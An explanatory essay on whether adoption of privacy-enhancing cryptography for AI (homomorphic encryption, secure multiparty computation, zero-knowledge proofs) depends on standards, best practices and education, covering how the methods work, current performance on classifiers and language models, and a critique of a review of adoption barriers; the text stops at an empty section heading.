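# Privacy-Enhancing Cryptography for AI: Whether Adoption Needs Standards, Best Practices and Education

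## What privacy-enhancing cryptography does for AI

Privacy-enhancing cryptography is a family of methods for computing on data, or proving facts about it, without revealing it. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or a message on a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data before working on it, so whoever runs the computer can read it. In 1978 cryptographers proposed computing directly on encrypted data, and in 2009 Craig Gentry described the first scheme that could in principle carry out any computation that way. Researchers have since adapted this and related methods to artificial intelligence, where the data is often personal and the models are trade secrets. Some of the methods now work for some AI tasks, but few organisations use them. A common explanation is that the field lacks standards, best practices and education.

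Suppose a hospital wants a company's model to read its scans. The hospital has too few scans to train a good model itself, and it may not share patients' images with outsiders. The company fears that a copy of its model would reach a competitor. *PrivDNN* (2026), a paper on partly encrypted neural networks, describes the arrangements that need no cryptography, each of which exposes the scans or the model. The company sees the scans if the hospital sends them, and the hospital can copy the model if the company sends it. A third party could take both and run the model, but it would then see everything. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, call this last difficulty the recursive oversight problem, in which the overseer ends up knowing more than anyone else and must itself be overseen.

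The two sides want to share only the prediction. In *Privacy-Enhancing Cryptography*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says more generally that parties should interact "without revealing extraneous private information to one another or to third parties". Three tools provide most of this protection.

### Fully homomorphic encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server compute on ciphertexts, the scrambled form of the data, and return an encrypted result. For example, a hospital generates a secret key, which it never shares, then encrypts a scan and sends the ciphertext to a company. The company runs its model on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted prediction, which the hospital decrypts. The company learns neither the scan nor the diagnosis, and the hospital never receives the model. Researchers call this private inference, which means running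 a trained model on a user's input without the model's operator seeing that input.

NIST's *Fully-Homomorphic Encryption (FHE)* gives the property in symbols. Let *m* be the scan and *f* the model. The hospital computes *c* = Enc(*m*), the company computes *c′* = Eval(*c*, *f*), and decryption yields Dec(*c′*) = *f*(*m*), the answer the model would have given on the bare scan. (In the approximate schemes that most AI work favours, it is very nearly that answer.)

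The company also needs the user's evaluation keys, which let a server compute on that user's ciphertexts without decrypting them. *Secure Inference on Homomorphically Encrypted Genotype Data with Encrypted Linear Models* describes two kinds, one for multiplying ciphertexts and one for rotating the values packed inside them. These keys can be very large. They took up about 1.8 gigabytes in a July 2026 demonstration that classified a 32-by-32-pixel picture as cat or not cat, according to slides from the *Hackathon* of the IETF, the body that writes internet protocols. The roles can also be split further, as in the genotype study, where the client encrypts the genetic data, the model's owner encrypts its parameters, and a separate evaluator computes on both without being able to read either.

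Much of the difficulty comes from the small set of available operations. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, explain that CKKS, the scheme most used in machine learning, can add, multiply and rotate lists of encrypted numbers. This suits neural network layers that consist of sums of products. Other functions, such as the softmax that turns scores into proportions, must be approximated with polynomials. Each multiplication also uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out the server must refresh the ciphertext through a slow procedure called bootstrapping. This is the main reason encrypted inference is so much slower than ordinary inference.

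Speed aside, FHE does not prove to the hospital that the company ran the model it advertised. To compute on encrypted data, the company must be able to turn a valid ciphertext into a valid encryption of something else. The result therefore decrypts properly whichever function the company applied.

### Secure multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Many MPC protocols use secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces that add up to the original. Suppose two hospitals want to know how many patients aged 31 to 60 they have together diagnosed with some condition. Brandão and Peralta, of NIST's privacy-enhancing cryptography project, use a similar example, with counts of 123 and 85.

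The hospitals agree to keep only the last three digits of every sum (arithmetic modulo 1,000). The first hospital draws two random numbers between 0 and 999, 417 and 902 in this example, and picks 804 as the third because 417 + 902 + 804 = 2,123, which leaves 123. The second hospital splits 85 into the shares 650, 238 and 197 in the same way. Each hospital sends a different share to each of three servers, and each server adds the two shares it receives.

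| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total, modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 123 | 417 | 902 | 804 | 123 |
| Shares of 85 | 650 | 238 | 197 | 85 |
| Sum on each server | 67 | 140 | 1 | 208 |

The servers release only the bottom row, which gives the right answer, 67 + 140 + 1 = 208. The operator of server 1 has seen 417 and 650, which by themselves are random numbers. Even servers 1 and 2 together cannot work out the first hospital's count. Its shares on those servers add up to 319, and since the missing share could be anything from 0 to 999, so could the count.

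However, all three operators together can read 123 by adding their shares. The scheme is private only if the servers do not collude, and no calculation can confirm that they don't, because operators who pool their shares in private leave no trace in the protocol. The servers should therefore belong to organisations with different interests. Protocols also differ in what they assume about the parties. The *Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (UN, 2023) distinguishes semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but study everything they see, from malicious parties, who may break it. Some protocols keep inputs private and outputs correct even when most parties cheat, but a majority must be honest to guarantee that every honest party also receives its result.

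Addition is easy because each server can do it alone. Multiplying two shared numbers means expanding (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃)(*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃), which produces terms such as *a*₁*b*₂ whose factors are on different servers. The servers have to exchange masked messages to compute those terms. Neural networks require many multiplications, so MPC mainly strains the connection between the servers, whereas FHE strains the processor.

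To read a scan using secure multi-party computation (MPC), the hospital splits every pixel into shares, and the company does the same with every parameter of its model. The servers run the model on the shares and send the pieces of the prediction to the hospital. *Federated Learning for Medical Image Analysis with Deep Neural Networks*, a review, describes PriMIA, a system that used MPC to classify pneumonia in children remotely while protecting both the images and the model.

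### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof (ZKP) reveals nothing except that a statement is true. It fills the gap that FHE leaves. Suppose an auditor has examined the company's model. The company publishes a commitment to the model, which fixes its parameters without revealing them. With each prediction, the company sends a proof that the committed model produced that output from that input. The hospital can check the proof without learning anything about the parameters.

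A ZKP alone does not hide the scan from the company, which, as the prover, ordinarily needs the input in readable form. It also does not show that the model is good, because a poor model run faithfully still yields a valid proof.

### Hardware and federated learning

Most surveys and policies group these three tools with others as privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs). The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy‑enhancing technologies*, for example, covers homomorphic encryption and MPC alongside trusted execution environments, federated learning and differential privacy. This grouping is reasonable for policymakers, but it can mislead anyone asking whether the cryptography has caught on, because these technologies have different technical foundations and different levels of adoption.

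A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that keeps data from the machine's operator. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that the hardware signs a certificate of exactly which code is running, which the user can check before sending anything. The user's prompt then travels encrypted to the protected machine, where the code inside the TEE decrypts it and runs the model on it. Because the model works on readable data, it avoids the heavy arithmetic of FHE, but the user has to trust the chip maker and trust that the chip has no exploitable flaws. Companies already sell this. For example, the Canadian AI company Cohere brought the technique to its hosted models in September 2026 (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*). Miller and others also call such services private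 inference, so a buyer cannot tell from the phrase on a product page whether the protection comes from mathematics or from hardware.

In federated learning, several hospitals can train one model together while each keeps its own records and shares only updates to the model's parameters. However, medical images can be reconstructed from those updates. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (2025) tested such an attack on unprotected updates and recovered one lung image almost pixel for pixel. When the researchers encrypted the shared values homomorphically, the same attack produced only noise, but the model's accuracy fell by about six percentage points. Federated learning is therefore best understood as a way to organize training, to which cryptography can add privacy protection.

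### What the output gives away

None of the tools above limits what people entitled to see the answer can work out from it. The two hospitals learned that they have 208 patients between them. The first hospital knows that it contributed 123, so it can subtract to get the other hospital's exact count, 85, even though the protocol worked correctly.

The UN handbook distinguishes input privacy from output privacy. Input privacy means that whoever does the computing cannot learn the inputs or intermediate values. Output privacy means that recipients of the published result cannot use it to infer more about the inputs than the data owners accept. FHE and MPC provide input privacy. Output privacy is a problem for AI models because their answers can reveal training data. *SoK* (2025), an overview of PETs in AI, lists two attacks of this kind: membership inference, which establishes whether a given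 person's record was in the training set, and model inversion, which reconstructs the training data. An attacker who sends encrypted queries and decrypts the replies can attempt both, and the encryption would hide the suspicious queries from the company running the model.

The usual remedy is differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that a published result reveals little about any one person. It protects the output, so it complements the cryptography. In Brandão and Peralta's example, 36 of the patients had visited both hospitals, so the true count is 172 and the simple sum of 208 is about 21% too high. If each hospital adds noise to its own count and the researcher sums the two, the result is 206.7, still about 20% too high, because noise doesn't remove duplicates. If the hospitals instead use MPC to match their records and then add noise to the joint count, the researcher gets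 168.3, an error of roughly 2%, without either hospital showing the other any records.

### Uses in AI

Developers have pursued private inference most visibly. Kun (2026), in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption*, presents four examples, including a credit card fraud detector and a recommendation system that suggests content without seeing the user's profile. Lim and colleagues consider language models. For example, a doctor might want a summary of a patient's history without showing the history to the model's provider.

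The second use is joint training. *Encrypted federated learning for secure decentralized collaboration in cancer image analysis* combined federated learning with homomorphic encryption so that several institutions could jointly train models on pathology and radiology images. The parties protect their training data from one another, and the finished model belongs to all of them.

Proofs about a model help people who depend on it but are not allowed to inspect it. Bluemke and colleagues imagine a public registry of audited models that would let a user check that a prediction came from the version that passed the audit, not a cheaper or altered one.

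External testing reverses the hospital's problem, because the company's own system is under scrutiny. Researchers want to test a private model for bias or dangerous abilities, but its owner will not release it. The testers also need to keep their questions secret. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), which reports on projects by OpenMined, an organisation that builds software for such access, points out that a company able to read the questions could train its model to pass the test. OpenMined used a secure enclave (a TEE) in that case. The same approach can open a private dataset to researchers, and OpenMined has begun a trial with Reddit to give researchers controlled bulk access to Reddit's data.

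### Stages of adoption

Whether anyone has adopted these tools depends on what counts as adoption. *Readiness Analysis for the Adoption and Evolution of Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (Hansen, Hoepman and Jensen, 2015), written for the EU's network security agency, rates PETs on a scale of idea, research, proof of concept, pilot, product and outdated. The later stages matter most for AI, and it helps to divide them a little differently.

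A demonstration shows that the computation is possible. On 30 November 2026 the company Belfort released Bel-0, which runs an eight-billion-parameter language model on encrypted prompts. This is a notable advance, since Lim and colleagues had judged such systems "far from practical deployment" earlier that year, but De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, tells users to enter only test data. In a pilot, real users run the system on real data for a limited time. *Privacy-friendly evaluation of patient data with secure multiparty computation* (Ballhausen, Corradini and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot with patient data from hospitals in Munich and Rome. Adoption properly begins with production, when an organisation relies on the system in its routine work. In the last stage, ordinary buyers, such as hospitals or banks with no cryptographers on staff,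 choose a product, pay for it and renew.

Hansen and colleagues' "product" level covers both of the last two stages, but in practice a technology can reach one without the other. Kun writes that converting a program by hand to run efficiently under FHE "requires a team of cryptographers". A technology company with such a team can run an encrypted service for years while hospitals have no such service to buy. Hansen and colleagues also warn that readiness does not guarantee quality, since a widely used tool may protect people poorly.

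### Three versions of the claim

Earlier work has suggested that something other than technology holds adoption back. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) suggested that privacy-preserving machine learning might need more standardization before it had a major effect. *SoK* found in 2025 that the field still lacked generally accepted standards and best practices. *We are not Future-ready* (2025) asked 25 AI developers in Europe what would help with privacy; 14 named rules and standards, and 10 named education. Statements like these often conflate three claims of very different strength.

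The weakest claim is that standards, best practices and education help some organisations adopt privacy-enhancing cryptography sooner, or more safely, than they otherwise would have. This is hard to doubt, but it doesn't show that adoption needs them, because a cheaper processor would help too.

The middle version of the claim is that adoption does not happen without standards, best practices and education. A single system in routine production with no standard behind it would refute this as a universal claim, but a narrower version could survive. Firms with their own experts may manage without standards, while ordinary buyers may not, because they cannot judge a cryptographic design for themselves. In that case, standards would be necessary for repeated purchase but not for production.

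The strongest version of the claim is that standards, best practices and education are sufficient for adoption once the technology works. This would be false if organisations still didn't use a tool that was fast enough, standardised and well explained, perhaps because no law required them to or because they profit from seeing the data. Hansen and colleagues give some reason to take that possibility seriously. They say that how quickly a technology matures depends somewhat on its complexity but more on the incentives to build it. Their example is the moon landing, which was barely a research idea when Kennedy announced it and took less than ten years. Whether the technology works also depends on the application, since a method may be fast enough for a fraud detector but far too slow for a chatbot.

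## Which AI tasks the cryptography can already handle

The claim that adoption needs standards, best practices and education depends on the tools already working. Where they don't work, that is enough to explain low adoption. A hospital would be sensible to reject an encrypted chatbot that takes half a minute to produce each word, and better training would not change that decision. Speed and memory are therefore the first things to check.

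### Where the time and memory go

FHE hides a message by mixing it with randomness and a small error, called noise. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how CKKS does this. The secret key is a polynomial *s*. To encrypt a message *m*, the user picks a random polynomial *a* and a small error *e*, computes *b* = −*a*·*s* + *m* + *e*, and sends the pair (*a*, *b*). All coefficients are remainders modulo a very large number *Q*. Without *s*, *b* looks random, but anyone who holds *s* can compute *a*·*s* + *b* = *m* + *e*, which is the message with a slight error in its last digits.

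Adding ciphertexts takes little computation, but multiplying them uses up *Q*. CKKS stores decimals as whole numbers by scaling them up. With a scaling factor of 1,000, for example, 1.5 × 2 becomes 1,500 × 2,000 = 3,000,000, and the server has to divide by 1,000 to get 3,000, which represents 3. This division also shrinks *Q* by about the same factor. Bootstrapping restores *Q* when too little is left for another multiplication.

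*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) uses settings that allow 13 multiplications in a row between bootstraps. Each bootstrap took 368 milliseconds on one Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU, roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 18.8 milliseconds per bootstrap on the same type of chip, with different software and settings. *Cinnamon* (2025), a paper on hardware for encrypted AI, reports that bootstrapping can account for 70–80% of an FHE program's running time.

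Neural networks use up 13 multiplications quickly, mainly because of the polynomials that replace their non-linear steps. In their paper on Themis, an open-source system for running a language model under FHE, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a bound on such a polynomial's degree that grows in proportion to the range of inputs it must cover. Language models produce a few internal values far larger than the rest, so the polynomial has to cover a wide range to include them. Even division is slow. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) timed the usual CKKS method for computing 1/*x* at about 45 seconds on a server CPU. They cut this to about 5 seconds by switching to a second FHE scheme, TFHE, which can look up a result in a table while the input and the result stay encrypted.

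An FHE program also can't inspect its data and skip unneeded work, as a normal program can, so it has to do the work for every possible case. When Kanpak and Unat's system picks the next word of a text, for example, it has to process every entry in the vocabulary, because otherwise the operator could see which one it had chosen.

Homomorphic encryption uses a lot of memory because its ciphertexts and keys are large. A full ciphertext in You and colleagues' bootstrapping benchmark holds up to 32,768 numbers, which would fit in 131 kilobytes unencrypted. The ciphertext takes up about 25 megabytes because it consists of two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each, and every coefficient takes up 47 machine words. One evaluation key with the same settings takes up about 124 megabytes. Rotating a ciphertext requires a separate key for each distance, so larger matrix calculations tend to need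 more keys.

### Google's four test models

The four examples in Kun's announcement of 14 August 2026 come from HEIR, Google's open-source compiler, which converts a trained model into a program that runs on encrypted inputs. Kun (2026) gives the timings in a more candid companion post.

| Model | Encrypted, one CPU thread | Encrypted, one GPU | Unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud detector | 2 s | not reported | 0.5 ms |
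| Network anomaly detector | 30 s | not reported | not reported |
| Content recommender | 5 min | about 0.5 s | 10 ms |
| Hotword detector | 20 min | not reported | not reported |

The fraud detector is about 4,000 times slower under encryption, but it takes two seconds, which is tolerable for many kinds of check. In the sample run its answer was correct, and encryption reduced its precision by about two bits. This is a very favourable case, because the network has only three layers, the transaction fits in a single ciphertext, and the program never has to bootstrap. The two seconds exclude network delays and the one-time creation and upload of the user's keys.

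The other three models are larger and need 60 to 90 GiB of memory. A GPU cut the encrypted run time of the recommender, which its developers adapted for FHE, from five minutes to about half a second. Kun calls the GPU time a 50-fold slowdown, but that compares it with an unencrypted run on a CPU, so the slowdown on equal hardware is probably higher.

The hotword detector, which listens for the phrase that wakes a voice assistant, takes 20 minutes to respond, which is too slow to be useful. Kun knows of several fixes that were not ready by the publication date. If a GPU sped it up by a factor of about 600, as it did the recommender, it would respond in two seconds, still slow for a device that people expect to react at once. A phone can do this job itself without sending the recording anywhere.

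### Language models

A language model first reads the prompt, then writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Researchers usually measure the two stages separately when the model runs under encryption. Reading is easier to speed up because the model can process all the prompt's tokens together, which fills the ciphertexts efficiently. Writing one token at a time leaves much of each ciphertext empty. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reduces that waste by repacking the data and storing earlier intermediate results in encrypted form for reuse.

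The table shows results from 2026. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B are open models from Meta with seven and eight billion parameters, and GPT-2 small is a much smaller OpenAI model from 2019.

| Work | Model and hardware | Reading the prompt | Writing each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, eight RTX 4090s | 85 s | 33 s |
| Yu and colleagues, Cachemir | Llama-3-8B, GPU | not reported | under 100 s |
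| Yu and colleagues, ROSETTA | Llama-3-8B, one A100 | not reported | 5.2–6.8 min |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one H100 | 366 s | not reported |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, one H100 | 4,630 s | 544 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, eight H100s | 25 s | not reported |

These figures are hard to compare. Park and colleagues timed one of the model's 32 blocks and multiplied to estimate the total. They also encrypted only the last 128 tokens of a 4,096-token prompt, assuming that most of a long prompt is harmless background. The ROSETTA team, which includes three people who worked on Cachemir, rebuilt Cachemir in its own software and measured 8 to 10 minutes per token on an A100, while the original figure was "less than 100 seconds". A fivefold difference between two papers may therefore be due more to the software and the chip than to the method.

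None of these speeds is fast enough for a conversation. At 33 seconds per token, a 100-token answer takes 55 minutes. Kanpak and Unat's system is the slowest in the table for its model size, but unlike the others, it generates the whole reply on the server, so the user can send a prompt and go offline. Earlier systems had to send encrypted scores back to the user, who decrypted them, picked the next token and encrypted it again. Kun knew of no system that avoided this exchange in August, two months before Kanpak and Unat's result. At their speeds, a 16-token reply from GPT-2 small would take over three and a half hours. By their formula, bootstrapping alone would take 26 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B, even with a short context.

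Speed is now a bigger obstacle than accuracy to running language models on encrypted data. The 2026 *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of survey) on private language models by Al Badawi and colleagues, of Duality Technologies and MIT, covers 20 systems built on CKKS. It found that good approximations of the non-linear functions in modern models preserve accuracy up to Llama-3-8B, correcting earlier surveys that had concluded FHE could not feasibly handle those functions. However, only a fifth of the implementations ran a standard, unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted. Encrypted inference was also still about 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference, and the survey calls it "operationally impractical" for many uses in which a person waits for the answer. Many commercial assistants also look up documents before answering, and another *SoK*, by Timofey Yaluhin, found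 no design that keeps this process confidential from query to answer.

*EnclaveX* (2026) measured overheads of 11% to 38% for running a language model inside a trusted execution environment on Nvidia's H200 chips, with lower overheads for longer prompts. A company that wants a private chatbot this year and is willing to trust the chip maker has little reason to wait for fully homomorphic encryption.

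Short classification tasks look much more feasible. BERT-Base, an older language model with 110 million parameters, can sort texts into categories without generating text. You et al. ran it on 128 encrypted tokens in 15 seconds on one H100 GPU and in about 5 seconds on eight. That is fast enough for a hospital to have an outside company's model flag clinical notes for review, if the notes are short and no one needs the result immediately.

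### Splitting the work between servers

MPC avoids bootstrapping, but the servers have to keep exchanging messages. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) compared it with FHE on the same hardware, using image classifiers and BERT models. The paper treats widely separated servers as the realistic case, because operators who must not collude can hardly share a building or a cloud provider. Its long-distance networks have a round-trip delay of 70 milliseconds, so a protocol with 100 consecutive exchanges would spend seven seconds waiting, however fast the servers were. Timings from two machines in the same room can therefore be misleading.

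Function secret sharing, a newer form of MPC, moves much of the communication to an earlier stage. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes how it works. Two servers hold shares of a value *x* and of a random mask *r*, and they reveal the sum *x* + *r*, which looks random. Each server then applies a prepared key to the sum, and the two outputs are shares of the function's result. Subtracting two values with the same mask would reveal *x*₁ − *x*₂, so the servers must never reuse a mask and need fresh keys for every inference.

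Huang and colleagues found that function secret sharing had the lowest online latency of the methods they tested, given enough bandwidth and storage, but that creating and distributing several gigabytes of keys accounted for most of its overhead. Reports that time only the online stage leave this out. Ma and colleagues made the keys 20–24% smaller and ran BERT and GPT-style models 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as Sigma, the previous best system of this type. This is solid progress, but it doesn't eliminate the key overhead. Cloud providers also charge by the amount of data sent, so a faster connection would not make MPC cheaper under current pricing.

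Some systems give part of the work to the user's machine. In *CipherGenome* (2026), which runs a genomic model, the server does the large matrix calculations on encrypted data, and the client computes the non-linear functions exactly rather than approximating them with polynomials. A window of 1,024 tokens took 6.85 seconds on two H100s. However, each token generated about 9 megabytes of traffic. That is about 9 gigabytes per window, which would take over a minute to send over a one-gigabit connection. The client also needed more than 6 GiB of GPU memory. These requirements are practical for a genomics laboratory but not for a patient with a phone.

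For MPC, then, the premise holds best when the institutions have good network connections and modestly sized models. They also have to find operators who will not collude, even if the protocols become faster.

### Keys for a million users

FHE needs only one server, but that server has to store evaluation keys for every user. The largest HEIR examples need about 40 GiB of them per user. Kun considers a service with a million users and estimates that the keys would fill 512 drives of 20 terabytes, at a cost of about $250,000. This doesn't follow from the inputs:

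- 40 GiB is about 42.9 gigabytes, so a million users need about 42.9 petabytes.
- 42.9 petabytes fill about 2,150 drives of 20 terabytes.
- At Kun's price of $500 per drive, the drives cost about $1.07 million.

The corrected bill is four times as high but still only about a dollar per user. Moving the keys is harder. A user with a 100-megabit connection would need almost an hour to upload them. For each request, the server then has to load the keys into the GPU's memory. This takes about 0.7 seconds at the 63 gigabytes per second that You and colleagues list for current workstation cards, which is longer than the recommender's entire encrypted calculation, at about half a second. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory cannot hold two sets of keys, so users would have to take turns.

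Most of the key material supports bootstrapping. Kun suggests that an application that can avoid it, as Apple's does, might need only 1 GiB of keys per user in the best case. The keys for a million users would then fit on about 54 drives, and a large GPU might hold the keys of 50 users at once. These savings favour shallow models, which are also the fastest.

### Which uses pass today

Kun offers four rules of thumb for spotting uses of private inference that could work now. The model is no more complex than those of about 2020. Both the user's data and the provider's model need strong protection. Few people use the service at the same time, and the server does not need to see the result.

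The first condition excludes large language models, but more models meet it than one might expect. Google engineers in some fields told Kun that transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, had not helped them, so their models had changed little since 2020.

The second condition applies because methods that need less computation than FHE work when only one side's information is sensitive. If only the user's data is sensitive, the provider can send the model to the user's device, as Google Maps did in late 2024 when it moved location history onto phones. If only the model is sensitive, the provider can keep it on a server and process unencrypted data there. FHE is worth the extra computation mainly when the user can't share the data and the provider can't share the model.

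The last condition is easy to overlook, as when a company wants to check a fingerprint without storing it. FHE hides the result from the company's server, so the server cannot decide whether to open the door. The user could decrypt the answer and report it, but an impostor would report a match. To prevent this, the user would have to supply a ZKP that the reported answer is the decryption of the server's ciphertext. Kun has heard that this is possible but that scaling it to schemes such as CKKS remains difficult. The proof would also add to the delay. This second-hand evidence concerns one narrow kind of proof and doesn't establish that a company can prove, at a reasonable cost, that an audited model produced a given output. The premise therefore remains unproven for the registries of audited models that Bluemke and colleagues imagined.

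Whether a product meets the conditions can depend on who holds the key. Google's fraud detector meets them if a bank encrypts its transactions and sends them to an outside specialist, because the bank can decrypt the warning, but not if cardholders hold the keys, because the bank would never see the warning. The recommender is fast enough on a GPU but does not meet the conditions for a consumer service with millions of users. Kun also concedes that the detector in the network anomaly example must first train on the customer's traffic, which in this set-up exposes the model to the customer.

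Kun names three uses that seem to pass:

- **Remote diagnostics.** A manufacturer checks a machine in a customer's factory without learning how much the factory produces. There are few customers, the reports can wait, and the manufacturer can charge for the service. Kun has heard rumours of such a system in use but has no public proof.
- **Analysis between two businesses.** Both have secrets, both want the result, and there are only two sets of keys to store.
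- **Occasional biometric checks**, for example when a new employee joins or someone loses a security badge. People do this rarely and may accept a delay.

The biometric case is weaker than the other two. An employer that issues a badge has to know whether the face matched, which brings back the problem of the hidden result. The check could work at a supervised desk, on a device the employer controls.

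### What faster hardware may change

Encrypted inference has become much faster. Researchers in 2025 needed 602 seconds to run BERT-Base on an A100, while a system by You and colleagues took 24.6 seconds on the same type of chip. For Llama-3-8B, a 2025 system cited by Park and colleagues took 295 seconds to process 128 tokens on eight H100s, and the system by You and colleagues cut this to 25 seconds. Both gains came from better algorithms and software on existing chips.

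Adding more GPUs helps less. You and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B just under four times as fast on eight GPUs as on one, because some steps have to wait for others and the GPUs spend time exchanging data. Speed also depends on memory access. A single H100 ran BERT-Base in 15 seconds, while a single RTX 5090, a consumer card, took 17.8 seconds even though it can do about three times as many integer operations per second. The researchers attribute most of the H100's advantage to its faster access to the large keys and constants in memory. A special-purpose chip would therefore need fast memory as well as fast arithmetic.

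Several companies are building such chips. *HEIR*, Ali's overview of the compiler, lists reprogrammable chips from Belfort, a processor from Cornami and an optical chip from Optalysys that does part of the arithmetic with light. Google's own AI chips (TPUs) can already bootstrap in 20 milliseconds, about as fast as one H100. As of 2026, Huang and colleagues knew of no custom FHE accelerator on sale. Kun expects GPUs and TPUs to bring FHE into production before custom chips reach data centres in large numbers. Huang and colleagues also expect hardware trends to favour FHE over MPC, since computing power usually improves faster than networks.

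Encrypted chatbots are still much too slow. The best system in the table would have to become about 165 times faster to write five tokens a second, which is roughly fast enough to keep up with a reader. Recent progress makes that speedup conceivable, but the models people want to use are also growing, and Kun puts the keys for the most advanced encrypted language models at hundreds of GiB per user. Consumer recommenders are closer to the speed they need, but key storage remains a problem. Accelerators may not solve it, since newer schemes with better latency tend to need larger keys. HEIR's developers are working on ways to keep fewer keys in memory at once.

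The cryptography can already handle fraud scoring for banks, machine diagnostics and analysis between two companies. One practitioner told Kun that if a client needs a report only once a month, "who cares if the HE computation takes a week to run?" If organisations with needs like these still don't use the cryptography, speed is unlikely to be the reason.

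## What organisations say stops them

Researchers have mostly studied the slow uptake of PETs by asking people in organisations about it. The widest collection of answers is *Between Promise and Practice*, a review by Lohmöller, Jeon and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. They conclude that the main obstacles are not technical, which they had not expected. If they are right, the case for standards, best practices and education is much stronger. However, their evidence is mostly about differential privacy, and the obstacles people mention may not be the ones that hold adoption back.

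### A review of 34 studies

In August 2025 the reviewers searched two academic databases for papers that named a PET and also contained the word "interview" or "perception". One expert screened the 520 results and dropped papers that were unrelated to business or dealt only with technology. Adding a dozen papers from reference lists brought the total to 34, published between 2012 and 2024. Of these, 23 are interview studies averaging 12 participants, five are surveys averaging 241 respondents, and two describe their authors' own deployments.

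The reviewers listed the obstacles each paper mentioned and classed them as technological, organisational or environmental. "Environmental" covers anything outside the organisation, such as laws, customers and suppliers. The table shows ten of the 37 obstacles they listed.

| Obstacle | Category | Papers | Share of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of training and education | organisational | 14 | 41% |
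| Choosing parameters | technological | 12 | 35% |
| Trade-off between privacy and useful results | technological | 11 | 32% |
| Changed workflows | organisational | 11 | 32% |
| Adoption costs | organisational | 11 | 32% |
| Unclear guidance on regulation | environmental | 8 | 24% |
| Lack of experts | organisational | 7 | 21% |
| Measuring whether the deployment worked | environmental | 5 | 15% |
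| Computational demands | technological | 4 | 12% |
| Lack of incentives | environmental | 3 | 9% |

Education gets the most direct support, since lack of training tops the list. The case for standards is weaker, because none of the 37 obstacles is itself a lack of standards. The closest is the difficulty of measuring success, which the reviewers connect with the lack of a standard way to assess a deployment. Several interviewees suggested standards as a remedy, but the reviewers found no agreement on what the standards should cover.

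### Whether the obstacles are technical

The conclusion depends partly on how the reviewers sorted the obstacles. They count "the complexity of the technology" among the "soft factors" that hold adoption back, which is an odd classification. Their organisational category also includes immature technology and a second entry for choosing parameters. In total, organisational obstacles are mentioned 111 times, technological ones 68 times and environmental ones 53 times. If complexity, immaturity and parameter choice are counted as technological, the first two totals become 95 and 84, which doesn't clearly show that soft factors matter more.

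Some organisational obstacles also have technical causes. Data scientists complain that MPC disrupts their work because they can no longer look at the raw data or run exploratory queries. Training courses will not solve this, because MPC is meant to keep people away from the raw data. *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination* (2025), which describes an MPC system for hospitals, reports a similar problem in model training, where encryption hides the loss curves that engineers use to track a model's errors and see what is going wrong.

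A bigger weakness is the mix of technologies. Fifteen of the 34 papers discuss differential privacy, five MPC, two homomorphic encryption and one TEEs. None covers ZKPs, and 14 don't examine any particular tool. Differential privacy usually needs little extra computation, but someone has to decide how much noise to add, which helps explain why parameter choice ranks so high. According to the reviewers, 53% of the differential privacy papers mention either parameter choice or the trade-off with useful results, against 16% of the others. (Those shares come to 11 papers, one fewer than the table gives for parameter choice alone, so there is a small error somewhere.) *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* (2025) also reports that practitioners have no established norms for choosing among the many versions of differential privacy. A standard could help with that choice, but it would not shorten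 a hospital's wait for an encrypted prediction.

The low figure for computational demands, 12%, is therefore hard to interpret, and it is not good evidence that speed hardly matters for encrypted AI. It represents four papers, and the reviewers say their design does not allow sharp distinctions between technologies. At most seven papers cover MPC or homomorphic encryption, so the share of these that report speed as a barrier could be anywhere from zero, if none of the four are among them, to more than half, if all four are.

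The search probably lowered the figure too. It used the phrase "secure multiparty computing", although most researchers write "computation", so it may have missed relevant work. The screening removed 194 papers because they reported only on technology, and engineers usually publish running times in such papers. Excluding them was reasonable for a study of perceptions, and the reviewers acknowledge that they may have missed technical experience reported elsewhere.

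People who have never tried a tool cannot say how slowly it runs. Some employees in the reviewed studies believed that nobody can analyse encrypted data. None of the 34 studies discusses key management or the assumption that MPC servers will not collude, probably because most respondents had not got far enough to encounter either issue.

There are smaller reasons to be cautious about the counts. The reviewers checked their coding with software that looked for sentences resembling each obstacle or motive, but only 29% of the sentences it flagged were correct matches. They also attribute the remark that adding noise feels like lying to an interviewee, but in the paper they cite, it comes from participants in someone else's experiment. These problems don't discredit the review, but a difference of one or two papers between obstacles means very little.

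### What the people who build the tools report

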